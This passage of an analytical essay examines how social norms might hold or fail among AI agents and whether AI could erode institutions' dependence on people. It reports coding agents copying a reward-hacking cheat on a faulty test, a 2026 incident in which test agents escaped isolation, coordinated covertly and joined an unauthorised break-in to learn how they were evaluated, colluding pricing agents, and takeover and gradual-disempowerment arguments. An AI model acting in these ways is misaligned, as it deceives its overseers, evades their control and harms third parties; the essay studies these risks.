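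Now suppose that a farmer who pumps while the other holds back suffers disapproval that feels like a loss of 2. Cheating is then worth 4 − 2 = 2, which is less than the 3 from holding back. Any loss greater than 1 would be enough to deter cheating. But a farmer who expects the other to pump will still pump, so there are two stable outcomes: both farmers follow the norm, or neither does. Bicchieri describes this as a norm turning a dilemma into a coordination problem, in which each farmer's choice depends on what they expect the other to do.

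If an AI agent runs the pump and doesn't respond to disapproval itself, the disapproval has to influence the agent's owner instead, as with the garden controller.

### What holds norms in place

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities manage fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that anyone could ruin by taking too much. In *Beyond Markets and States*, she reports that people in laboratory experiments overharvested when they were isolated and anonymous, but took less once they could talk to each other, although nothing bound them to what they said. Her large studies of irrigation in Nepal and of forests around the world also challenged the belief that governments always manage such resources better than their users do.

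The communities that lasted shared some features. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* lists clear boundaries, contributions in proportion to benefits, a say for users in changing the rules, and monitors who check both the resource and its users. P2P Foundation's *Elinor Ostrom's Eight Commons Governance Design Principles* adds penalties that start small and increase. Most of these features help people see who is cheating and respond before others stop following the rule.

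AI agents could be easier to watch than farmers, since software can record everything it does. But the records usually belong to the agent's owner or to a platform, and others who deal with the agent can't read them.

Reputation is harder to carry over to agents because owners can copy and rename them, though a register could attach it to the owner. Cheating must also lower an agent's reputation score enough to matter. In one simulated market, each new score is 0.9 times the old score, plus 0.1 if the latest trade was honest. An agent that cheats in every tenth trade would keep a respectable-looking score of between about 0.85 and 0.94 out of 1.

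Shame and guilt make people follow norms even when nobody is watching. Bicchieri describes them as an internal monitor that replaces other people's scrutiny. Nobody knows whether language models feel anything like shame, but only the effect on behaviour matters for a norm, and training can make a model refuse to cheat. Such a refusal might be steadier than human guilt, but an owner who dislikes it can choose a different model.

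Punishing people is often unpleasant for whoever does it. Suppose a cheat costs each of 100 villagers $1, and confronting the cheat costs one villager $5 in time and bad feeling. If the confrontation prevents the loss, the village gains $95 overall, but the villager who does it ends up $4 worse off. Many people do it anyway, out of anger or principle. An agent told to look after only its owner's interests wouldn't. But if complaining cost only a cent, even that agent would find it worthwhile, so agents might sustain norms that people are too busy or too embarrassed to enforce, though false complaints would also cost only a cent.

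Repeated dealings make some of this unnecessary, just as fear of a price war can stop sellers from undercutting each other. If one farmer's cheating would end the cooperation for good, holding back is worthwhile as long as there is at least an even chance that they will share the well again after each season. Agents' ability to remember every past dealing helps, but an agent that exists for one purchase has no future dealings to protect.

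### What agents do when they can cheat

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) tested several of these supports in the simulated market with the reputation score. The market's 18 agents, all copies of DeepSeek-V3, each produced one of three goods and benefited only from the other two. Each unit cost 1 to make and brought 3 to an agent that needed and consumed it, so an agent that made two units and swapped both earned 4. But an agent could accept another's goods and deliver nothing. Ng and Shen told every agent that it owed the others no loyalty and should maximise its own total.

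The researchers compared talk alone with seven additions to it, including public reputation scores, binding contracts, paid punishment and the power to cut off trading partners. Over 200 rounds, they introduced up to 16 saboteurs into the market. Mediation, which let agents hand a trade to a neutral program that either carried out both sides or cancelled it, held up best. The researchers then rewrote the saboteurs' instructions six times to find a better attack, and the most effective one reduced the honest agents' gains by 13.3%.

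This is good news for markets but provides little evidence about norms. A mediator that delivers both halves of a trade removes the chance to cheat, so nobody has to care what others think. It is more like the escrow service that holds a house buyer's deposit than a social norm.

Other experiments test cooperation more directly with public goods games, in which players pay into a shared pot that grows and is then divided equally. If four players share a pot that doubles, each dollar paid in returns 50 cents to every player, including the one who paid. The group gains, but each player does better by paying nothing. Ng and Shen summarise work by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues in which players could pay to punish those who contributed too little. Ordinary language models contributed 69–94%. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, contributed 27–63% and often reasoned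 towards paying nothing.

In Bicchieri's account, people mostly follow norms by default and weigh whether to comply only when they would obviously lose something by complying. A reasoning model may weigh this every time. If so, better reasoning could weaken cooperation unless training also gives models a reason to cooperate.

Letting agents choose their partners seems to increase cooperation a great deal. Fu and colleagues found that cooperation in public goods games rose from 0.19 to 0.85 on a scale of 0 to 1 when agents tracked reputations and could cut their links to agents that cheated. Tewolde and colleagues found that, without a formal mechanism, every model they tested cheated in every dilemma. So the results depend heavily on the instructions and on what the agents can do to each other.

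Cooperation among agents can be bad for people. The pricing agents kept prices high by cooperating with each other at buyers' expense.

### A crowd of people and a crowd of copies

Norms can also collapse, sometimes quickly. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) explains how, using the example of a riot. A person's threshold is the number of others who must join before that person does. In a square are 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and soon all 100 are rioting.

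If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first rioter still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, so the riot ends there. A newspaper would report a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

The outcome also depends on chance. If each crowd of 100 is a random sample from a city with evenly spread thresholds, about 37% of crowds contain nobody with threshold 0, so nobody riots. Another 14% or so contain one such person but nobody with threshold 1. About half of all crowds therefore produce at most one rioter.

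The example probably makes cascades look more fragile than they are. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior makes the outcome less sensitive to small gaps like this one, presumably because someone with threshold 2 occasionally acts after seeing only one other person do so.

Suppose instead that the square holds 100 copies of one AI agent, each with a threshold of 10. No copy joins if nine outsiders break a rule, but all 100 join at once if ten do. The copies are harder to set off than Granovetter's first crowd, but none will hold out once the threshold is reached. A test with only nine rule-breakers would miss this and make the copies look safe.

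Getting the copies to stop is also hard, because after the ten outsiders leave, each copy still sees 99 others breaking the rule, which is far above its threshold.

Real copies are less uniform than this, because language models choose their words partly at random and each copy may have seen different things. But a group of copies can still switch suddenly from one norm to another.

### Groups that get stuck

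In De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, the groups consisted of 50 copies of one model, each holding one of two opinions. At each step, the researchers told one agent what all the others thought and asked for its own view. Agents had no memory of earlier steps. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the chance that an agent chose the first opinion nearly always fitted

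*P*(*m*) = ½{tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)] + 1}.

Here *m* is the first opinion's lead, which ranges from −1 when everyone rejects that opinion to 1 when everyone holds it. The model's own bias is *h*, and *β* measures how strongly the model follows the majority. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1.

With *β* = 2 and *h* = 0.1, an agent in an evenly divided group picks the first opinion about 60% of the time. If 80% of the group holds the second opinion, *m* is −0.6 and the agent picks the first only 12% of the time. A group that starts there will settle with more than 95% of its members on the opinion each of them slightly disfavours. With *β* = 2, this can happen whenever *h* is smaller than about 0.27, so the group can change suddenly even though each agent responds smoothly.

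More than 60% of opinion pairs could trap groups of Google's Gemma 3 27B in this way, and about 30% could trap groups of ChatGPT. In one test, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that never changed their minds to a group of 50. The group switched to the other opinion and kept it after the 35 agents left. On another question, about renewable energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

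The paper warns that small numbers of hostile agents can tip a group's opinion, but its experiment added 35 hostile agents to a group of 50, making them over 40% of the total. Agents also give up nothing by stating an opinion, so the experiment measures conformity and leaves out the sacrifice that norms require. Still, it suggests that a group of well-behaved agents can settle on a position that none of them would choose alone.

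### Conventions that agents invent

Agents can also create conventions without anyone planning them. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, put 24 copies of a model in a naming game. In each step, two agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five encounters and did not know it belonged to a larger group. With three of the four models, the whole group was using one letter by the fifteenth round, and groups of 200 also settled on a single letter.

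The researchers then added agents that always used a different letter, to see how many it took to overturn the convention. In human experiments, the figure is about 25% of the group. For the models, it ranged from 2%, or about one agent in 48, to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned one letter without any of these added agents.

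So nobody can simply apply the human figure to AI agents. A convention among agents might survive a determined campaign to change it or collapse after a single fault, and the only way to find out is to test the specific model with the specific convention.

Testing a single agent would not be enough to predict which norm a group will adopt. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, simulated groups of agents using four models' recorded choices between two words. Groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly identical preferences. Larger groups were more predictable, and beyond a certain size, which varied from two agents to about 10,000, groups that reached agreement always picked the same word. Large populations of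 one model may therefore be easier to predict than small ones, provided somebody tests them at full size.

All this concerns conventions, where agents gain by matching each other. Breaking a rule for one's own benefit is a harder test.

### How cheating spread among coding agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied reward hacking, or passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most running on GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Agents had instructions not to use special tricks to pass the tests, and to stop and explain if a task was impossible. Agents in teams could also read a shared record of their teammates' programs, usually marked "accepted" or "rejected".

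| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| An unmarked cheat and a warning from an honest agent | 20% |
| An accepted cheat and the same warning | 82% |

The figures come from separate experiments with the same model and fit Bicchieri's two beliefs fairly well. A teammate's cheat shows what others do, and the word "accepted" suggests that the group approves. Rejecting the cheat removes the approval but leaves the example, and about a third of agents still copied it. The reviewer had let through only one cheat in 172, so better detection would hardly have helped.

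Another explanation is that agents just learned how to cheat from the record. Every honest program failed, and the cheat was working code. Vaid accepts that this probably accounts for some of the copying. But it can't explain why the same code spread much more when marked as accepted, or the first cheats in a team, which came before there was anything to copy. Of 68 lone agents, 30 cheated after merely reading a sentence saying that programs passing the visible tests would be accepted.

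In Granovetter's terms, many of these agents had a threshold of one. Seeing one accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, and seeing three raised it to 94%. For GPT-5.6 Terra, one raised the rate from 17% to 58% and three raised it to 68%, so about a third of its copies did not cheat even after seeing three. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Mixing models might therefore stop a bad habit from spreading to every agent, though the experiments did not test mixed teams. The ranking of models may also change with the task, since in another study Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

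Cheating spread more slowly in larger networks. Vaid placed one permanent cheat in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' work without any verdicts. The share of agents cheating grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds. It was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. All 3,055 agents then followed the rule on a second problem. In another experiment, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of other agents. The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. Replacing an agent may therefore be a good way to get rid of its bad habits, even though it causes so much trouble for courts.

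Warnings reduced cheating much more when they came before the system had accepted a cheat. In teams with one unmarked cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 did after one warning and 2 after two. This resembles what Ostrom found about monitoring, except that the agents' monitors had only a few moments to speak up.

### Whether agents wear away human norms

Agents may also affect norms among people. Suppose a tennis club of 100 members has an unwritten rule that nobody books more than one court a week. Each member would give up on the rule only after seeing a certain number of others break it. That number is 5 for one member, 6 for the next, and so on up to 104. Then some newcomers get agents to make their bookings, and the agents take every free court. Four such newcomers change nothing, but a fifth leads the member with the lowest threshold to break the rule too. That makes six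 people breaking it, which is enough for the next member, and soon everyone is booking extra courts.

In this scenario, agents can damage human norms without intending to, just by not recognizing an unwritten rule. The risk would be greatest where large numbers of agents act among people and under people's names.

One reply is that people copy only those whose behaviour and opinions matter to them, a group Bicchieri calls the reference network, and members may not regard a booking program as part of theirs. But this protects the norm only if members can tell which bookings agents made. Otherwise they just see six courts booked in a neighbour's name. The club could also limit bookings in its software, which would keep courts available but replace the norm with an enforced rule.

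Another reply is that language models have learned about norms from an enormous amount of human writing on manners, fairness and fault. An agent built on such a model can probably tell that taking every court is rude. But knowing a norm is not enough to make an agent follow it. Vaid's agents broke the rule even though it was in their instructions.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue for norm-competent agents, which would understand the reasons behind a norm and apply it sensibly in new situations. They think lists of preferences can't give agents this ability, because a preference records what someone chose but not why. Written principles often fail when circumstances change, as when an AI moderator bans members of a minority for reclaiming a slur. They would instead give AI systems a structured account of what people value, but describe this approach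 as still mostly theoretical. It would help an agent that misunderstands a norm more than one that understands it but copies what most others do.

Developers can also train models to respect norms, and some seem to have succeeded. Claude Opus 5.5's record in Vaid's tests would be impressive for people under the same pressure. Bicchieri notes that in public goods experiments with people, cooperation falls steeply once somebody stops cooperating. An agent that kept its word however many others stopped cooperating could stop such a decline.

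It is less certain that people would choose such agents, since owners may prefer one that gets them the court. Shame normally stops people from pushing into a queue, but someone who would never do it in person may not mind if software does it out of sight. Pushiness doesn't always get better results, as the instructions to bargain hard in Project Deal showed. Where it does, respect for norms will depend on whether other people can find out whose agent was being pushy.

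### Norms about conduct nobody sees

Human norms can change quickly, and Bicchieri cites smoking and sexual mores as examples. One respected person can start a change. In one village, many people believed that a mother's first milk was dirty, but the chief's wife breastfed her children from birth. The children stayed healthy, and other women began to copy her.

For human norms, though, "quickly" usually means years, because people have to notice what others are doing and become confident that opinion has shifted. In Vaid's networks, cheating nearly tripled in three rounds of work. If agents keep changing how they behave, people may settle on a norm about conduct that has already stopped.

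People also can't disapprove of what agents do if they don't know about it. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident involving about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal security tests. The agents were supposed to work in isolation but found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up the work and developed their own conventions. About 700 of them joined an unauthorised break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to learn how OpenAI was evaluating them. The agents coordinated very well, but people outside the group didn't know what they were doing.

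People can have norms about conduct they don't see. Few see their neighbours' tax returns, yet many disapprove of tax evasion. In Bicchieri's account, people can form expectations from what a trusted source says. Burbank's home water reports worked this way for water use that neighbours couldn't see, such as showers and the watering of fenced lawns. A similar report could show people how often their agents cancel bookings or break promises compared with other people's agents.

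Such norms would work well only if the information behind them were accurate. People can keep following a norm that no longer exists, like the gangsters in the television series *The Sopranos*, who copied what they wrongly took to be Italian customs. A false rumour that everyone's agent lies in negotiations could become true if owners respond by allowing their own agents to lie.

Norms about how people use agents look easier to sustain than norms about everything agents do. If a club member knows who sent an agent to grab courts and which courts it took, they can disapprove of that person without understanding how the agent works.

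## Whether institutions serve people only because they need them

Social disapproval works best on people who depend on their neighbours. Companies and governments likewise depend on people, as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences, and this gives them a reason to treat people reasonably well. If AI agents did most of the work, institutions might run faster and more smoothly but have less reason to treat people well.

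### Being needed and being in control

People can control an institution directly, through votes, ownership or the courts. They can also influence it simply because it would struggle without them. The history of the Scottish Highlands shows what happens when people have only one kind of influence.

Until the 1740s, a Highland clan chief's power depended on how many men he could call out to fight, so he had a reason to keep many tenants on poor land. The British government then broke the clans' military power, and landlords found that sheep farms paid better than small tenants. Over the next century they evicted thousands of families. The land market coordinated land use well, in that land went to whoever would pay most, but it no longer served the people living there, most of whom had no vote and no legal right to stay.

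In 1884 Parliament gave many of the remaining small farmers the vote. After years of rent strikes and land occupations, they elected their own members of parliament in 1885, and in 1886 Parliament passed a law protecting them from eviction. Their landlords needed them no more than before, but direct political control made up for that, though too late for the families who had already gone.

### Kulveit's argument

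In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give a six-step argument that AI could end society's dependence on people almost everywhere at once.

1. Economies, states and cultures give people roughly what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, and partly because they cannot function without human work and thought.
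3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Failure in one system makes failure in the others more likely.
6. If all of them drift, people could permanently lose the power to command resources or affect what happens.

In this argument, competition pushes firms and countries to hand decisions to AI, so no AI system has to seize power. A firm that checks every decision loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps human generals falls behind one that automates. The argument does depend on AI continuing to improve, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share.

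Most income is paid as wages and then spent by households. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of American output at around 60% and consumer spending at around 70%. Cafés sell coffee because people want it and have earned the money to pay for it. If AI does the work, people lose their wages and spend less unless they have some other income.

The change could speed itself up. Firms stop training people for jobs they expect to automate, which makes those people easier to replace. Minimum wages, payroll taxes and safety rules also raise the cost of employing a person but not of running an agent.

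In the mild outcome, people get richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks. In the severe outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, leaving many who can't afford necessities even though the economy is booming.

States need their citizens' taxes, and they rely on soldiers, police and officials, who might refuse an order. In August 1991, a KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev soon collapsed. An automated force might have carried out the order. Dependence also explains some of what states do for their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that South Korea and Taiwan became democracies partly because their autocratic governments had needed an educated workforce.

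Culture is the least familiar part of the argument. Ideas have always needed people to hold them and pass them on, which limits how much an idea can harm its followers and still spread. The Shakers, an American religious movement that required celibacy, had thousands of members in the 19th century and have only a handful today. If AI systems can write, spread and respond to ideas, a creed could keep spreading even if it ruined every person who believed it.

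The paper's early example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. People wrote so much about Sydney that descriptions of it entered the training data of later models. Llama 3.1, another company's model, would behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but the pattern had spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

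### How one failure weakens the cure for another

States regulate companies and public opinion restrains states, so these systems can protect people by correcting each other. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also spread harm, as when tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape both policy and attitudes to smoking.

The paper also argues that using one system to repair another can overload the one doing the repair. Suppose automation eliminates most wages and the government replaces them with a monthly payment. People can then afford to live, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. The paper describes this as shifting the burden to the state, which has to keep serving people's interests while its reasons for doing so weaken.

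Tobacco also shows that economies, states and cultures can reinforce each other in people's favour. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, and only about 11% did by the early 2020s. Scientists, courts, taxes and changing social norms reduced smoking even though the industry had spent heavily to influence all of them. But the decline took half a century, and institutions still needed the people who brought it about as workers, jurors and customers.

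### A state that lives on automated firms

Automation might change a government's incentives. Suppose a country taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%, and automation triples its output while cutting wages by three-quarters.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 600 | 150 |
| Profits | 400 | 2,850 |
| Tax on wages | 180 | 45 |
| Tax on profits | 80 | 570 |
| Total revenue | 260 | 615 |

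Suppose a training scheme costs 10 and raises wages by a tenth. Before automation, it brings in 18 in extra tax, so even a selfish government would pay for it. After automation, it brings in only 4.5, so a government would run the scheme only if it cared about its citizens or had to answer to them.

The government comes to depend on firms for revenue instead. If ten equal firms earn all the profits, each pays 57 in tax, so losing one would cost the government more than losing every wage earner in the country.

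Automation removes one of the state's reasons to be generous, but it also makes generosity easier to afford. On the same figures, a 25% tax on profits would let the state replace all 450 of the lost wages and still have 307.5 left for everything else, compared with 260 before.

### What oil states show

Some states are already funded by money that their citizens do not earn, usually from oil. Political scientists call them rentier states. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as evidence that governments become less responsive when they need their citizens less. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison for states that would depend on taxes on AI. It recommends taxing tokens, the units of text that AI models process, and passing the tax soon, while governments still have a reason to look after people.

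The evidence on oil is more mixed than this comparison suggests. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries with more oil tended to be less democratic. But oil-rich countries differ from others in many ways, and some were autocracies long before they produced oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over time, using data going back to 1800. They reported in 2011 that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make countries more autocratic in the long run, and might even have made them less so.

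Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross answered in 2014 that treating this long period as a whole hid a change in oil's effect. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Governments then nationalised the industry and received the money themselves, and from about 1980 oil did seem to help autocrats stay in power. If that is right, oil's effect depends on who gets the money and what kind of state receives it. Norway was a well-established democracy when it found oil in 1969, and has remained one.

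Alaska may be the closest match to the imagined state. It abolished its income tax in 1980 as oil money arrived, and since 1982 it has paid every resident a yearly dividend from an investment fund built on that money. When oil prices fell, the governor roughly halved the 2016 dividend, and the state's supreme court ruled that residents had no automatic right to the full amount. In 2018 voters elected a governor who promised to restore the full amount, but legislators have mostly paid less than the old formula would give. Alaskans kept their democracy, but their dividend depends on each year's budget. The US Constitution also protects Alaskans, so their case can't show what an independent state would do.

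Judging by oil states could understate the danger, because even the richest of them need people to serve as police and soldiers, and a fully automated state would not. Unlike an oil field, an AI company can also threaten to move.

### If people still own everything

Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, disputes this argument in detail in his notes *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough. He accepts that wages may disappear, but points out that the income would then go to the owners of capital, who are people and could have AI invest for them. Even if AI agents earned wages, cheap copying would push their pay down towards the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest.

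Davidson also asks why competition would lead to AI owning property. A person can compete perfectly well by letting unsupervised agents make as much money as possible and keeping the profits.

People may lose their share of wealth even if they start with most of it. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who held most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began and lost ground to entrepreneurs. Differences in saving can have this effect. Suppose all capital earns 20% a year, households spend three-quarters of their return, and a group of AI-run companies reinvests everything. If the companies start with 1% of all wealth, they will have half of it after about 34 years. This matters only if no person can claim the companies' profits, and today shareholders can.

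Property also has to remain secure through political change. A worker who loses their savings can earn more, but someone who lives on investments and loses them has no other source of income, so a single unjust law does far more damage to that person.

Ownership seems a good answer to the claim that all people will lose economic power, but it doesn't help those who own little. Davidson agrees that the changes point strongly towards wealth in few hands. His rough guess is that extreme concentration of power, or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals, is about ten times more likely than a future in which well-behaved AI leaves everyone powerless. But a family without shares may not be much better off if a few rich people ignore its needs than if machines do.

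### Votes, and people nobody needs

Arbel and colleagues propose companies run by AI agents, which could hasten this loss of influence. They reply that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. Governments could also redistribute the gains, starting with people who lose their jobs.

Pensioners are good evidence that institutions can serve people whose labour they don't need. Most have stopped working, yet rich democracies spend a great deal on them. In 2024 the British government took a winter heating payment away from most pensioners. They could not go on strike, but complaints from them and their supporters led the government to restore the payment to about three-quarters of pensioners the next year.

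Pensioners are also protected because their children still work and vote, most workers expect to grow old, and many pensioners paid into the system for decades. If nobody worked, no one would have working relatives to speak up for them. The pensioners' victory shows that people can defend themselves without being economically useful, at least while the rest of society still is.

A vote also matters only if it changes what the government does. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who rely on AI to advise them on which laws to pass, draft those laws, and interpret existing ones. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that an institution that treats human judgement as an expensive bottleneck will bypass it. People then get less practice at judging, which makes bypassing them look even more reasonable next time. They end up with voting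 rights and formal authority but little real power.

The British monarchy shows how much formal power can differ from real power. The king must still approve every act of Parliament, but no monarch has refused since 1708, and officials collect taxes in his name that he cannot spend as he likes. Critics of the comparison reply that kings were forced to give up power. Parliament's supporters executed one in 1649 and its allies drove out another in 1688, so later monarchs knew that resistance was dangerous. That makes the monarchy a better model of a takeover by violence or threat than of a gradual decline.

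### If agents stay loyal

People might keep their influence if every agent faithfully carried out its principal's wishes. Davidson suggests that everyone could have an AI system that represents their political interests, and that truthful AI would warn leaders before they lost control. He also thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to AI that is more competent and better motivated than people.

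This answer works only if the agents are loyal to the right people. A tax authority's agent might be loyal to the authority, the president or the public, and these loyalties conflict. If government agents obey their institution, officials may end up approving whatever is convenient for it. A republic could also turn into a personal dictatorship, without anyone disobeying an instruction, if its agents obey one leader.

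Loyalty also doesn't settle conflicts between principals. If ten fishing companies each have a perfectly loyal agent, the agents may still deplete the fish stock, because each company gains by catching more. Better agents could help the companies negotiate a limit, but only if the owners want one.

Agents that represent people slightly wrongly, as in the book-swapping experiment, also cause a slower drift. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before autonomous agents. If such teams do better work but express their members' values less faithfully, they could still win, and more of the economy would reflect values that don't quite match anyone's.

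On culture, Davidson expects people's money to protect them, since they will still be the customers. Davidson also expects that people who fall for harmful content will visibly do badly, and that others will copy those who flourish. This underrates how much culture shapes what customers want. Davidson's own attempt to make the case for gradual disempowerment relies on that effect. In it, people come to prefer assistants that flatter them and play down the risks, and they treat anyone who warns them as an attacker.

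### Whether competition forces the handover

Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist handing decisions to AI to lose to those who don't. Davidson doubts that this pressure is strong enough to ruin the people at the top. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and dozens of people control them. These people deal with each other repeatedly, so each can punish the others for breaking an agreement, and they would have excellent advice. He finds it hard to imagine them losing power by competing with each other when they could see it coming.

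Defenders of the argument have two good replies. First, people who would all gain from an agreement can still fail to reach one if they disagree about how to divide the gains. Second, a leader might knowingly accept a deal that brings wealth and power for life but leaves AI in charge afterwards. Once some leaders took such deals, their rivals would find it harder to refuse.

Competition may also stop well short of replacing everyone. Customers may prefer human nurses, and the slow-adoption argument holds that many firms will take years to reorganise. A society where people still do a fifth of the important work would be very different from one where they do none, because those people could still cause disruption by striking.

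*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) turns this thought into a condition, for AI with interests of its own. Let *D* be what the AI would lose if people stopped cooperating, *C* what a conflict with them would cost it, and *s* the share that people need to stay above their baseline, roughly what they would have without a deal. Institutions can protect people only while

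*D* + *C* > *s*.

For example, suppose people need 5 units of resources, which an AI could keep for itself. If it did, it would lose 3 units without their cooperation and 4 in a conflict. People are safe because the total loss of 7 is more than the 5 it would gain. If the AI stops needing them, it would lose only the 4 from conflict, which is too little to protect them.

The paper accepts that economic growth makes people cheap to satisfy. It adds that people lose nothing if AI can get what it wants without taking anything they have, but they need land, food and energy, which AI may also need. Laws could protect people even after they had lost all leverage, but only if whoever enforced them stayed on people's side. The condition that AI can get what it wants without taking from people is little help in judging agents that want only what their owners want, because the danger then comes from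 the owners.

### The fall in labour's share

If AI were already making workers less necessary, their share of income should be falling. It has fallen in the United States, but the decline began long before AI agents.

Kulveit and colleagues describe labor's share of income as remarkably stable for over a century, which plays down the more recent fall. Its level also depends on whether the measure counts only employees' pay or adds part of what self-employed people earn.

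Labour's share of income fell markedly in the 2000s, and economists have blamed cheaper machinery, imports from countries with lower wages, weaker unions and the growth of very profitable firms that employ few people for their size. Older kinds of automation probably contributed too. Part of the fall may come from a change in accounting, since statisticians now treat spending on software and research as investment, which raises measured profits.

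AI could also lower labour's share of income without replacing anyone. If wages stay at 50 while other incomes rise from 50 to 52 because chip makers earn unusually high profits, labour's share drops from 50% to 49%, even though nobody has lost a job or taken a pay cut. To distinguish this from replacement, economists would need to check whether pay and hiring had fallen most in the firms that use AI most.

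Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, sees the labour market as a reason for hope. In an October lecture at Harvard, Ball rejected a "silent consensus" in the AI industry that machines will inevitably replace people as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball argued that people who hold this view would have predicted far more unemployment by now, had they known how capable AI would be. Ball conceded that it would undermine this optimism if autonomous AI companies succeeded against human competitors. The published version, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), includes a note that the views are Ball's own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

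Low unemployment is weaker evidence than it seems. In a simple model Kulveit and colleagues include, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, because people become more productive at the remaining ones. Wages in the model collapse only shortly before automation is complete. Good wages in 2026 are therefore consistent with both Ball's view and the view Ball rejects.

### Delegating a task and delegating authority

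People delegate a task when they choose the goal, set the limits and can take the work back. They delegate authority when they let someone else choose goals or make rules that bind other people. A hospital delegates a task when it uses AI to read X-rays, but it delegates authority if it lets AI decide, with no appeal, which kinds of patients deserve treatment.

In November 2026 a public argument broke out over how much authority to give AI. Mills (2026), in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions who said some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems.

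Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said that society would want to hand "life-critical" decisions to AI, that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their enemies used them first, and that AI might one day help distribute economic resources. But he had also said that people would want to stay in charge of many things even if they made worse decisions. A spokesperson added that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

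Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and compared government by AI to an autocracy that justifies itself by its efficiency. In a follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), Amodei distinguishes governing from specific tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, where more automation could save lives. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that the reply did not address his earlier remarks.

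Rivals had already publicly taken the other side. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with that criticism, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). All of these companies sell AI, and Anthropic had sold shares to the public the week before, so each had a commercial reason to sound reassuring.

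These executives take similar positions in public: none says that AI should govern, and all sell systems that take over more and more work. They have said much less about tasks that carry authority. Letting AI fire weapons, for example, removes the soldier who could refuse to shoot at a crowd, and needing soldiers is one of the ways that states still depend on people. "Life-critical" decisions could likewise mean steering a car or choosing who gets the last hospital bed, which also carries authority.

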